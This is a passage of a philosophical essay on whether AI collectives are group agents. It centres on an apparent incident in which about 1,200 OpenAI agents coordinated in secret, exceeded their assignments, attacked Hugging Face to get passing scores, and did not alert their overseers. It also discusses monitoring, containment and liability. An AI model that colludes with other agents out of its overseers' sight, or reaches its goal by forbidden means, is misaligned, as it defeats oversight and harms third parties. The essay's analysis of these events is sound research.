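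Some members gave up their own chance of success to help the group. Certain experiments could produce useful information but would probably ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer got approval only on condition that it accepted "permadeath". Another, which still had a very large budget, hesitated but then agreed to end its run early. But an agent that had proposed one such experiment abandoned its own attempt because the risk to its task seemed too high.

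These stories are less certain than the message counts. The investigators had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it studied and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

### Applying the conditions for agency

On List's account, a group agent needs representations, goals, and the capacity to act on them. The agents shared a store of findings that newcomers read and built on. It included the false belief that OpenAI would check how each agent had obtained its answer, and this belief shaped the group's work for days. The agents could have passed with an answer they had found within hours. The belief resembles a false finding in the purchasing committee's file. However, any agent could have reached the same belief alone by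 reading the published ExploitGym paper, which several had read.

The obvious candidate for the group's goal is a method that would let any agent pass. The group pursued several approaches to this at once and kept working on them as members came and went. The busiest coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, so the group was not a single agent with 1,200 tools.

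It is less clear that the group ever decided to attack. One agent posted a promising result, another reproduced it, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active during this period took part. A group agent might adopt a new plan in this way, but individuals can also converge by copying one another, as shoppers do when they join a queue because it is long.

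The group's achievements don't settle the question either. Wijk and colleagues think it reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. In an October 2026 interview in *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman 2026), Matija Franklin of Google DeepMind asked List whether cases like this are early signs of group agency or just collectives of individual agents. List called them scary for society and fascinating to study, and began by discussing how many individual inputs can be pooled. In the 1990s the political theorist Nicholas Miller took a class's multiple-choice exams and constructed an imaginary student who gave the most common answer to every question. This student did much better on average than the real ones. Nobody would call the imaginary student an agent, so a collective can outperform its members without being one.

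The goals of individual agents can explain the sacrifices, even though these look like better evidence of a collective agent. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to wreck its own task, but many volunteers believed they had already failed. One reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", so it had little to lose by volunteering. That doesn't explain why it wanted to help, but Wijk and colleagues report that agents had a general inclination to help their "peers". Because this is a goal of individual members, they are more like List's striking workers than like parts of one agent.

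### Copies pursuing the same score

*Models Don't Go Rogue*, a Cybernetic Forests essay critical of dramatic accounts of the incident, emphasizes that about 95% of the agents were instances of a single internal model. Near-identical agents with the same assigned goal and similar obstacles will tend to reach the same conclusions and find each other's plans sensible. Two agents devised the same convention for sorting messages, apparently independently and about five hours apart.

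Training may explain the cooperation too. Patel writes in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026) that OpenAI had been training the model to collaborate with other agents and to persist when a task seemed impossible. Wijk and colleagues also heard from a researcher that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, but they could not pursue this because it was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI also removed some details of the model's training from their published account. Those details might have shown better than any of the messages whether the members' training is enough to explain what the group did.

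Two episodes help separate the model's contribution from the group's. Agents had been in unauthorised contact since May, during training. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh system, which erased their messages, and it restarted its tests the next day. Agents were communicating again within a day. They had no earlier messages to learn from, so the tendency must have come from the model and its circumstances. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the messages that the attackers had left and adopted one of their conventions, so the record did pass that convention from one set of members to the next.

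A group of copies can still be a group agent. But every member here had been told to get a passing score, so, as in Riedl's guessing game, it is very hard to tell a goal of the group from the members' own goals. A researcher could try to separate them in a sealed simulation by adding agents that have no test to pass and know only the jobs they receive, and then removing the original members. If the group kept finding new ways to pursue a passing score, the members' own goals would no longer explain it.

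Something a little like this happened on 12 July, when many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. The attack then dwindled, which counts slightly against a durable group goal, although the group had also lost much of its workforce and had learned little at Hugging Face that helped with the scoring. This collective is a much better candidate for agency than Moltbook, but its members' shared goal and readiness to cooperate explain most of what it did.

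### "Civilizations" and "tribes"

Patel, a podcaster, describes the events as the rise and fall of three secret "civilizations", the second of which attacked Hugging Face, and compares two of the coordinators to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. After an angry reception, Patel added a defence, which Wright (2026) quotes at length in *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. Patel would call an alien species that behaved this way a civilization, and sees no value in avoiding words such as "intention" when nobody can understand the behaviour without them.

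This is a good defence of using intentional language about the members. It is hard to explain why an agent asked strangers for help without mentioning that it was trying to pass and believed its task was impossible. But "civilization" describes the whole, and it isn't clear that the word implies group agency. Ancient Greek civilisation contained many cities that fought one another and had no plan of its own.

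In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) argues that we can predict agents better by treating them as human-like than by thinking of them as mere programs. According to Goedecke, treating them as human-like accounts for the hierarchy, the sacrifices and the refusals to cooperate, whereas someone who thinks of them as mere programs needs a new theory for each. Goedecke compares this with saying that Amazon "wants" something even if no employee does. That comparison is about groups, but most of Goedecke's evidence is about how individual agents treated each other. Explaining both sacrifice and refusal after the event is also not the same as predicting which agents would do which.

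"Tribe" is a more exact proposal. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, contrasts it with "swarm", the word most news reports used. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member responds to its neighbours, without leaders or shared rules. A tribe has norms, members who make sacrifices for it, and institutions that outlast them. Morris finds all of these among the OpenAI agents. The veto rules and the handover between coordinators do fit a tribe better than a flock.

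But Morris also writes that the agents were "becoming conscious of themselves as a community", which goes beyond the evidence. The agents called themselves a "collective", but models trained on human writing could use that word without being conscious of anything. A tribe also needn't be a group agent, because people can share customs for centuries without any means of forming a common goal and acting on it.

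Much of the public argument conflated agency with consciousness. Wright reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth thought Patel's language could lead people to conclude that AI agents are conscious and deserve legal rights. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2026) separates the two. It treats AI sentience as vanishingly unlikely, yet largely agrees with an OpenAI researcher known as roon that avoiding human comparisons at all costs is now more dangerous than making them. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports a disagreement within Google DeepMind. Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to stop using terms like "self-sacrificing", while the philosopher Henry Shevlin warned that people who see these systems just as tools will underestimate them.

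### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Several experts objected to the word "rogue" before details about the group were public. "Was this really running amok? No," the computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, argued that the models had no agenda of their own. Buckley said people had built a test that rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed some security controls, and underestimated the models.

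In *Going rogue*, Olle Häggström quotes Buckley and accepts nearly all of this, but finds the conclusion deeply misleading. Häggström compares the incident to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips pursues that task so relentlessly that it causes a catastrophe. Such an AI never acquires a new goal. If it doesn't count as rogue, then hearing that an AI "didn't go rogue" is no reason to relax. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* similarly argues that playing the incident down misses the point, even if the AI was in some sense only doing what OpenAI had told it to.

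It was doing so only in a limited sense. The instructions restricted how agents could complete their tasks, and agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* adds that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Häggström's argument is therefore stronger. But it doesn't help decide whether there was a group agent, because a single agent and 700 agents acting individually can both pursue an assigned goal by forbidden means.

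### The case against the company

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, sees the incident as a case of a company neglecting basic engineering practice. She calls talk of autonomy and intent a "convenient framing" that lets OpenAI absolve itself while making its products look unstoppably powerful. The economist Christian Catalini, whom Wright quotes, says such talk directs attention to the wrong problem and the wrong solution. He thinks AI companies are in a race and security gets in the way of winning it. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, also blames human failures and inadequate safeguards. The Verge's *The rise of AI 'civilizations' and the fall of corporate responsibility* describes a dispute in which word choice can shift responsibility from a company to the AI it built.

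This is the dilution argument applied to a real case, and the criticism of OpenAI is strong. On 4 July, three days before the tests restarted, the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and fixed a vulnerability but, on Patel's account, failed to realise that the agents were communicating. It then launched tens of thousands more agents, many with impossible tasks. Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that he did not know why AI companies don't take what he considered the elementary step of analysing their agents' logs.

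None of these failings depends on whether the collective was an agent. If a zoo leaves a cage open and a tiger mauls a visitor, the zoo is negligent even though the tiger is an agent on List's definition. An explanation of why the tiger attacked is compatible with an explanation of why the cage was open. Similarly, Catalini's account of the race may explain why OpenAI took too little care, but it can't explain why most agents joined the attack and some refused. His account also relies on group agency, since it explains OpenAI's conduct by the incentives of the organisation as a whole. Khlaaf could drop her claim that the models had no autonomy or intent without weakening her case against OpenAI.

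Such language doesn't always excuse the company. Patel's essay uses it, yet calls AI training "kinda sloppy" and suggests that OpenAI was lazy about its scoring. Readers might still blame the company less after a vivid story about Philip and Alexander, although Carro and Lagnado's participants did blame a negligent developer.

List's comments in October suggest a practical reason not to overlook the company's responsibility. A court can punish a corporation by taking its assets, and List asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system. These 1,200 agents had no assets, and many had stopped running before Hugging Face locked out the rest. OpenAI has assets and a stable identity, and according to Fortune, liability in such cases could well fall on the developer.

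### The remedies and the cost of being wrong

Each description directs a developer or regulator to a different part of the problem.

| Description | Remedies it suggests | What would be lost if it were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A group agent with its own goal | Monitor the agents' messages as a whole; clear shared records as well as stopping members | The developer clears the records, but the same model organises itself again; the public may excuse the company |
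| Many copies pursuing one score | Remove impossible tasks; stop rewarding success by forbidden means; use more varied models | Nobody checks the records, which pass plans and methods to the next set of agents |
| A negligent company | Isolate agents properly; review logs routinely; make the developer pay for harm | The company improves its security, but the agents' tendency to organise survives wherever they can communicate |

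The mistake in the first row nearly describes what happened in early July, although OpenAI erased the messages without knowing what they were. The last row matters because isolation is a remedy only for agents that are supposed to work alone. Many customers want agents that work in teams and therefore have to communicate. Treating the incident purely as a containment failure offers no remedy for those teams. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

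The company might also have been less careless than it looks, since the independent investigators did not examine its safeguards or its response. In that case, a finding of negligence would be unfair, but Hugging Face would still receive compensation under a rule that makes developers pay for harm regardless of fault.

These remedies are largely compatible, and reading the agents' messages together is worthwhile whichever of the three descriptions is right. Some changes to training are harder to justify without knowing which one is. If OpenAI trained its models never to cooperate with agents they had not been told about, another such group would probably be less likely to form, but the models would also be less useful in open markets, where agents constantly meet unfamiliar agents. That loss of usefulness is easier to justify if the tendency to organise comes from the model than if it depends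 mainly on impossible tasks, which OpenAI could simply remove.

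## Whether either error is systematically worse

If one error were always worse than the other, a developer deciding how to retrain its models after an incident like the one at Hugging Face could choose to risk the less harmful one whenever it was unsure whether a collective was an agent. Some writers on AI favour erring towards seeing agency and others favour erring against it, but there are good reasons to doubt that any fixed policy is right.

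### The case that under-attribution is worse

The argument for leaning towards agency starts from the "super-agent" that worries Jørgensen and colleagues:

1. A group agent that nobody has recognised could do enormous harm.
2. The harm could stay hidden, because nobody is watching the group as a whole.
3. By the time anyone noticed, it might be too late to undo.
4. Mistaking an aggregate for an agent mostly wastes effort, and people can stop whenever they like.
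5. So when in doubt, we should treat a collective as an agent.

The second premise has the best support. Reid and colleagues point out that investigators of a multi-agent system may have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards, and that some outcomes have no single point of failure. Someone who examined the members one by one for a fault could therefore find nothing. The first and third premises are plausible but still rest mostly on imagined cases. OpenAI's agents did real harm, but the goals of the individual agents explain most of it, and Hugging Face was able to lock them out.

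The fourth premise is true of monitoring but not of everything people might do once they regard a collective as an agent. The purchasing manager can stop reading the committee's file tomorrow. But if a legislature let AI collectives own property, withdrawing that right years later would disrupt everyone who had signed contracts with them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which is about AI consciousness, warns that over-attribution could lead to unwarranted limits on how people monitor and test AI systems. Someone who inferred that a collective has feelings because it is an agent might oppose the monitoring that the argument recommends.

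The main objection is that the argument would justify precautions against almost any network. If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny probability of agency justifies them, and almost any network has a tiny probability of being an agent. The manufacturer's payroll software, email server and thermostats all exchange signals. A manager who monitored every such network for hidden aims would have no time left to monitor the purchasing committee.

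A defender can narrow the argument by requiring a specific goal and some way for the group to hold it. This excludes empty goals that fit any behaviour. It also excludes the thermostats, which share no record or target, but not the record-keeping committee, which has both.

This rules out the silliest cases, but an unlimited possible harm would still justify unlimited spending on the rest. Seeing too much agency could also be catastrophic. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which people give AI systems the political rights of adult humans and the systems use those rights against human interests. If either error could be catastrophic, we can't decide which way to lean from the possibility of catastrophe alone. The argument does justify a more modest policy of leaning towards attributing agency when the collective has some means of holding a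 goal and the precaution is cheap and easy to stop.

### The case that over-attribution is worse

The opposing argument is that over-attribution is more common, suits the companies that build AI, and weakens accountability now, whereas hidden group agents are mostly hypothetical. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes a philosophical case for the worry about accountability, arguing that giving AI systems different roles and letting them negotiate may make them look more like agents, but doesn't by itself make them agents that can have commitments and answer for them. On this view, treating such systems as autonomous obscures the humans who authorised them. The paper's example is autonomous weapons, which public accounts often portray as making life-and-death decisions outside human control.

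That is a more demanding kind of agency than List's. Even if *Asymmetric Communication* is right that no AI collective has it, the record-keeping committee could still have a goal that the manager ought to monitor.

The claim about frequency is hard to assess. Anthis and colleagues found that Americans saw more of a mind in AI in 2023 than in 2021, and that by 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. But these answers are about feelings in AI generally and are more than three years old. The people who classify AI collectives at work are often engineers and safety assessors, and if they test members only one at a time, they are more likely to see too little agency in the collective. Nobody seems to have counted how often either error occurs with collectives.

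There is better evidence that over-attribution suits developers. The law firm Baker Botts reports that some defendants have argued that the AI system, not the company, caused the harm. California has barred this defence since 1 January 2026. The provision, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, prevents anyone sued for developing, modifying or using an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". A California Assembly analysis records a 12–0 vote for the rule in the Judiciary Committee.

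People's readiness to blame an AI can leave victims worse off, even when the law doesn't let the AI take the blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories about accidental harm, such as one in which an AI deleted a business's data, and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

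Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) had assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. The company does not necessarily inherit the AI's share the way an employer answers for an employee. The table illustrates this with three jurors who gave identical first answers about a leaked manuscript. Its last column assumes a loss of $100,000 and a common rule that deducts the victim's share of the fault from the compensation.

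| | Victim | Company | User | AI | Victim can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| One juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $90,000 |
| Another juror's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $88,000 |
| The remaining juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $75,000 |

In 71 of the 97 cases (73%) in which a juror had blamed the AI, the victim's or the user's share of the blame rose noticeably. Some of these jurors had only scaled up the remaining shares to total 100%, as in the $88,000 row. On a stricter measure that allows for such scaling, jurors still assigned extra blame to the victim or user in 26 of 95 cases (27%). All participants received the same message between the two rounds, so some of these changes may only reflect that people answer inconsistently when asked the same question twice.

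The study supports the worry about accountability, but it is less clear that over-attribution is the cause. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the stories. The correlations were 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and neither was clearly different from zero. Convincing people that AI has no mind might therefore do little to stop them from blaming it. But participants weren't asked how much of a mind they saw in the AI systems in the stories, and none of the stories compared a collective with a single system.

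Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect the whole award from any company or user that used AI carelessly. This would help a victim when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim, because the court would still deduct the victim's share.

### Developers' incentives in both directions

Developers can also gain from under-attribution. We usually blame the person who misuses a kitchen knife, not the manufacturer, and a developer that describes a collective as a set of tools can similarly blame the customer who set it up. It can also save money by testing each tool separately. Long and colleagues expect companies and governments that profit from AI to encourage people to see it as a mere object and to make moral concern for it seem fringe.

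California's law removes one of these incentives and leaves the other. A developer can no longer argue that its agents acted on their own, but defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people. A developer can therefore argue that the customer misused the agents. It might also argue that nobody could have foreseen what several agents would do together, which is close to the banned excuse, and courts will have to decide how the two differ.

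Describing a collective as parts can weaken accountability. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI in their bank-hacking story as two components, participants blamed the human user less than when it was described as a single system.

A company can also use both descriptions, selling customers "a team of AI colleagues" while telling a regulator that the product is ordinary software. Bye and Kuhlmann accuse institutions of something similar, saying that universities offer lonely students chatbots with names, first-person speech and a caring manner, even though institutions treat attachment to such systems as the user's mistake. If companies choose whichever description suits them better with each audience, their incentives don't make either error worse in general, but regulators have reason to compare what a company tells its customers with what it says in its legal filings.

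### Different verdicts for different purposes

Another position is that neither error is worse in general, because the harm depends on what people do as a result, which varies from one decision to another. On this view, the manager can start monitoring the committee's file on weak evidence of agency, and the auditor can require strong evidence before accepting "the system decided" as an excuse.

The law already works somewhat like this. California in effect sets the threshold for one excuse so high that no evidence of agency can meet it, and a court can apply the rule without classifying the AI. Leibo and colleagues recommend splitting up legal personhood more generally, so that an AI could be subject to penalties without having a vote. They compare this with property, where someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person,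 partly to recognise the local Māori people's relationship with it, without claiming that the river was conscious. Fourie also separates legal from moral agency, and notes that corporations are conventionally treated as legal agents but that it is contested whether to treat them as moral ones.

The manufacturer can consistently treat the committee as an agent in one decision and not in another, just as somebody who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain can take an umbrella without cancelling a picnic. The manager and the auditor can both put the probability of group agency at 0.3 and act differently on it. A firm would be inconsistent if it told a court that the probability was 0.9 and put 0.02 in its safety report, using the same definition of agency in both. Auditors could check for this by requiring the firm to record a single estimate, along with the definition it used, before any dispute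 arises.

Leibo and colleagues would answer the critics differently, because they hold that personhood is a status communities confer for practical reasons, so there is no underlying fact for two verdicts to contradict. That is a reasonable account of who can sign a contract. It doesn't help the manager predict whether the committee will split its orders to get around a spending limit, because the committee's behaviour doesn't depend on the status anyone gives it.

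A more practical worry is that an auditor who reads "the agent dropped the supplier" in the engineers' monitoring reports may become more willing to accept the excuse. With the losses assumed earlier, monitoring the committee reduces the average loss by 2, and accepting the excuse instead of rejecting it adds 6. If every committee eventually faced a complaint, the label would have to change the auditor's decision more than a third of the time to outweigh the benefit of monitoring. If only one in ten did, the label could not outweigh that benefit even if it changed the decision every time.

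These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured how easily such labels spread. The jurors' second answers suggest that correcting a label may not undo its effects, since jurors who were told that an AI cannot bear fault often didn't shift all of the AI's share to the company. Avoiding the problem in the first place would be safer. Engineers could write that they monitor "A, B, C and their shared file together", and name the person who answers for the orders in the same report.

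### Which costs institutions count

Bye and Kuhlmann argue that institutions count only the costs of seeing too much in a chatbot, which would explain why over-attribution so often looks like the worse error. OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many protested that something in their conversations had mattered to them, and on Bye and Kuhlmann's account, the response was to treat the protests as further evidence of unhealthy dependence.

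Bye and Kuhlmann also describe how such a view can produce its own evidence. Institutions warn that a way of using chatbots is abnormal, so users stop talking about it and designers stop supporting it. People then cite its rarity as proof that it was never worth supporting. Bye and Kuhlmann add that scientists long considered it cautious to deny that animals had experiences and later had to change their minds, but accept that this history doesn't show that chatbot users are right.

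The neglected harms may still be small, and some of them don't belong in a comparison of the two errors. Bye and Kuhlmann hold that overruling people's accounts of their own experience harms them even when the institution is justified in doing so. If so, that harm comes from how the institution treats its users, and it isn't a cost of under-attribution because it would occur even if the institution were right about the chatbot.

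Their point about incomplete accounts also applies to AI collectives, although what is left out depends on who gives the account. A safety team looking for super-agents can easily forget that a company might use its findings as an excuse, and a critic of that company can easily forget to ask what happens if the agents do have a common goal. The self-confirming pattern can also occur with collectives if a developer tests agents only separately, then cites its lack of records of group aims as a reason not to test them together.

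Their point about users' testimony is much harder to extend to collectives. People know things about their own conversations with a chatbot that an institution doesn't, but the purchasing manager has no such knowledge of the committee's goals. If the manager says the committee is trying to keep eight weeks of stock, an engineer can test that by changing the target, and it doesn't insult the manager if the claim turns out to be false. The firm should still take such reports seriously, because the people who work with a collective every day may be the first to notice a pattern worth testing.

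### The comparison with moral status

Long and colleagues discuss both errors in detail, but in relation to whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. They argue that when one error is clearly worse, we can risk the other instead, as we plausibly should with animals. *Dangers on both sides* gives the example of chickens, where we would lose little by treating them well even if they turned out not to matter morally.

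Long and colleagues think both errors could do grave harm in the case of AI. If AI systems matter morally and we neglect them, the number harmed could grow almost instantly, because running copies of a model takes far less computing power than training it. If they don't matter and we care for them anyway, we could take resources away from people and animals who need them. Long and colleagues conclude that treating AI systems as mere objects by default is not safe, since under-attribution seems reasonably likely as well as harmful. They don't recommend the opposite default either, but want companies to assess their systems and prepare for both possibilities.

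This doesn't show that the two errors are about equally bad when the question is group agency, because overlooking the record-keeping committee's agency harms the firm and its suppliers rather than the committee. The questions of group agency and moral significance may overlap in some cases. Long and colleagues take seriously the possibility that "robust agency", a capacity to pursue goals through things like planning and reasoning, is enough for moral significance even without consciousness, and a very sophisticated collective might have it. Meeting List's three conditions wouldn't be enough, because they set a much lower standard.

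Long and colleagues argue that people more readily see minds in things that have eyes, look cute or move at human speed, and less readily when they think about the mechanism behind the behaviour or profit from treating the thing as an object. They therefore suggest that people may over-attribute moral significance to digital companions and overlook it in systems such as trading algorithms. Something similar probably happens with collectives. Many people over-attributed agency to Moltbook, but few would probably do so with a handful of purchasing agents that share a file. If so, neither error is more common across all collectives.

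### Whether reducing one error increases the other

As in Douglas's dioxin example, an assessor with fixed evidence can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose 30 of 100 collectives are group agents and the rest are aggregates. An assessor who demands very strong evidence might miss 18 group agents and wrongly flag 2 aggregates, while a more lenient assessor with the same evidence might miss 3 and wrongly flag 28. But if the lenient assessor also changed each collective's target and observed the result, they might wrongly flag only 7 aggregates without missing any more group agents.

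A crude correction can reduce one error just by making an observer more reluctant to see minds anywhere. For example, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) found that safety training that discouraged language models from claiming to have minds also made them attribute less of a mind to many other things. Denying that the ocean has a mind does little harm, but the models also attributed less of a mind to animals than people do, despite considerable evidence of animals' mental capacities.

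The same study found that models could make both errors at once. They attributed more mind to technological artefacts and less to animals than people did, even when the researchers had bypassed the safety training. These results concern what language models say about minds, so they don't show how people would judge groups. They do suggest that a campaign saying "AI groups are never agents" could make engineers less likely to look for shared goals. The auditor only needs to learn that a collective's agency does not excuse the people who deployed it, which would not make anyone worse at finding group agents.

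### Making both errors at once

An observer can make both errors about a single collective by drawing its boundary in the wrong place. Suppose A and B share their file and target with D, an agent that runs the warehouse, while C only follows instructions from the legal department. A, B and D form a group agent. The manager concludes from the organisation chart that the group agent consists of A, B and C.

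The manager is then treating an aggregate as an agent and overlooking a real one. If spending rises, the manager may replace C, which has no influence on the target, and never read the messages in which D arranges storage for the extra stock. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because a more sceptical manager would stop believing in the wrong agent but still miss the real one, and a less sceptical manager would be more confident in the wrong one.

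The debate about AI consciousness has a similar problem. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that anyone who attributes consciousness must say which physical process the evidence is about, and that redrawing the boundary of that process may change which evidence belongs together. *From cacophony to hierarchy* discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's view that the AI one talks to is a thread tied to a single conversation. If threads are what matter morally, one popular model might involve millions of subjects. Someone who credited the model with a single mind would then be seeing a subject where there was none and missing the millions that existed.

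A mistake about the goal can have the same double effect, even when the boundary is right. Suppose the committee always pays one supplier early, and the manager concludes that the committee values the relationship. In fact, the supplier gives a 2% discount for early payment, and the committee cares only about keeping eight weeks of stock at the lowest cost. The manager has credited the committee with a loyalty it doesn't have and underestimated how single-mindedly it pursues savings. The manager therefore promises the supplier another year of business, but the committee switches to a rival as soon as one offers a better price. Asking the supplier to suspend the discount for a month would have revealed both mistakes, because the committee would have stopped paying early.
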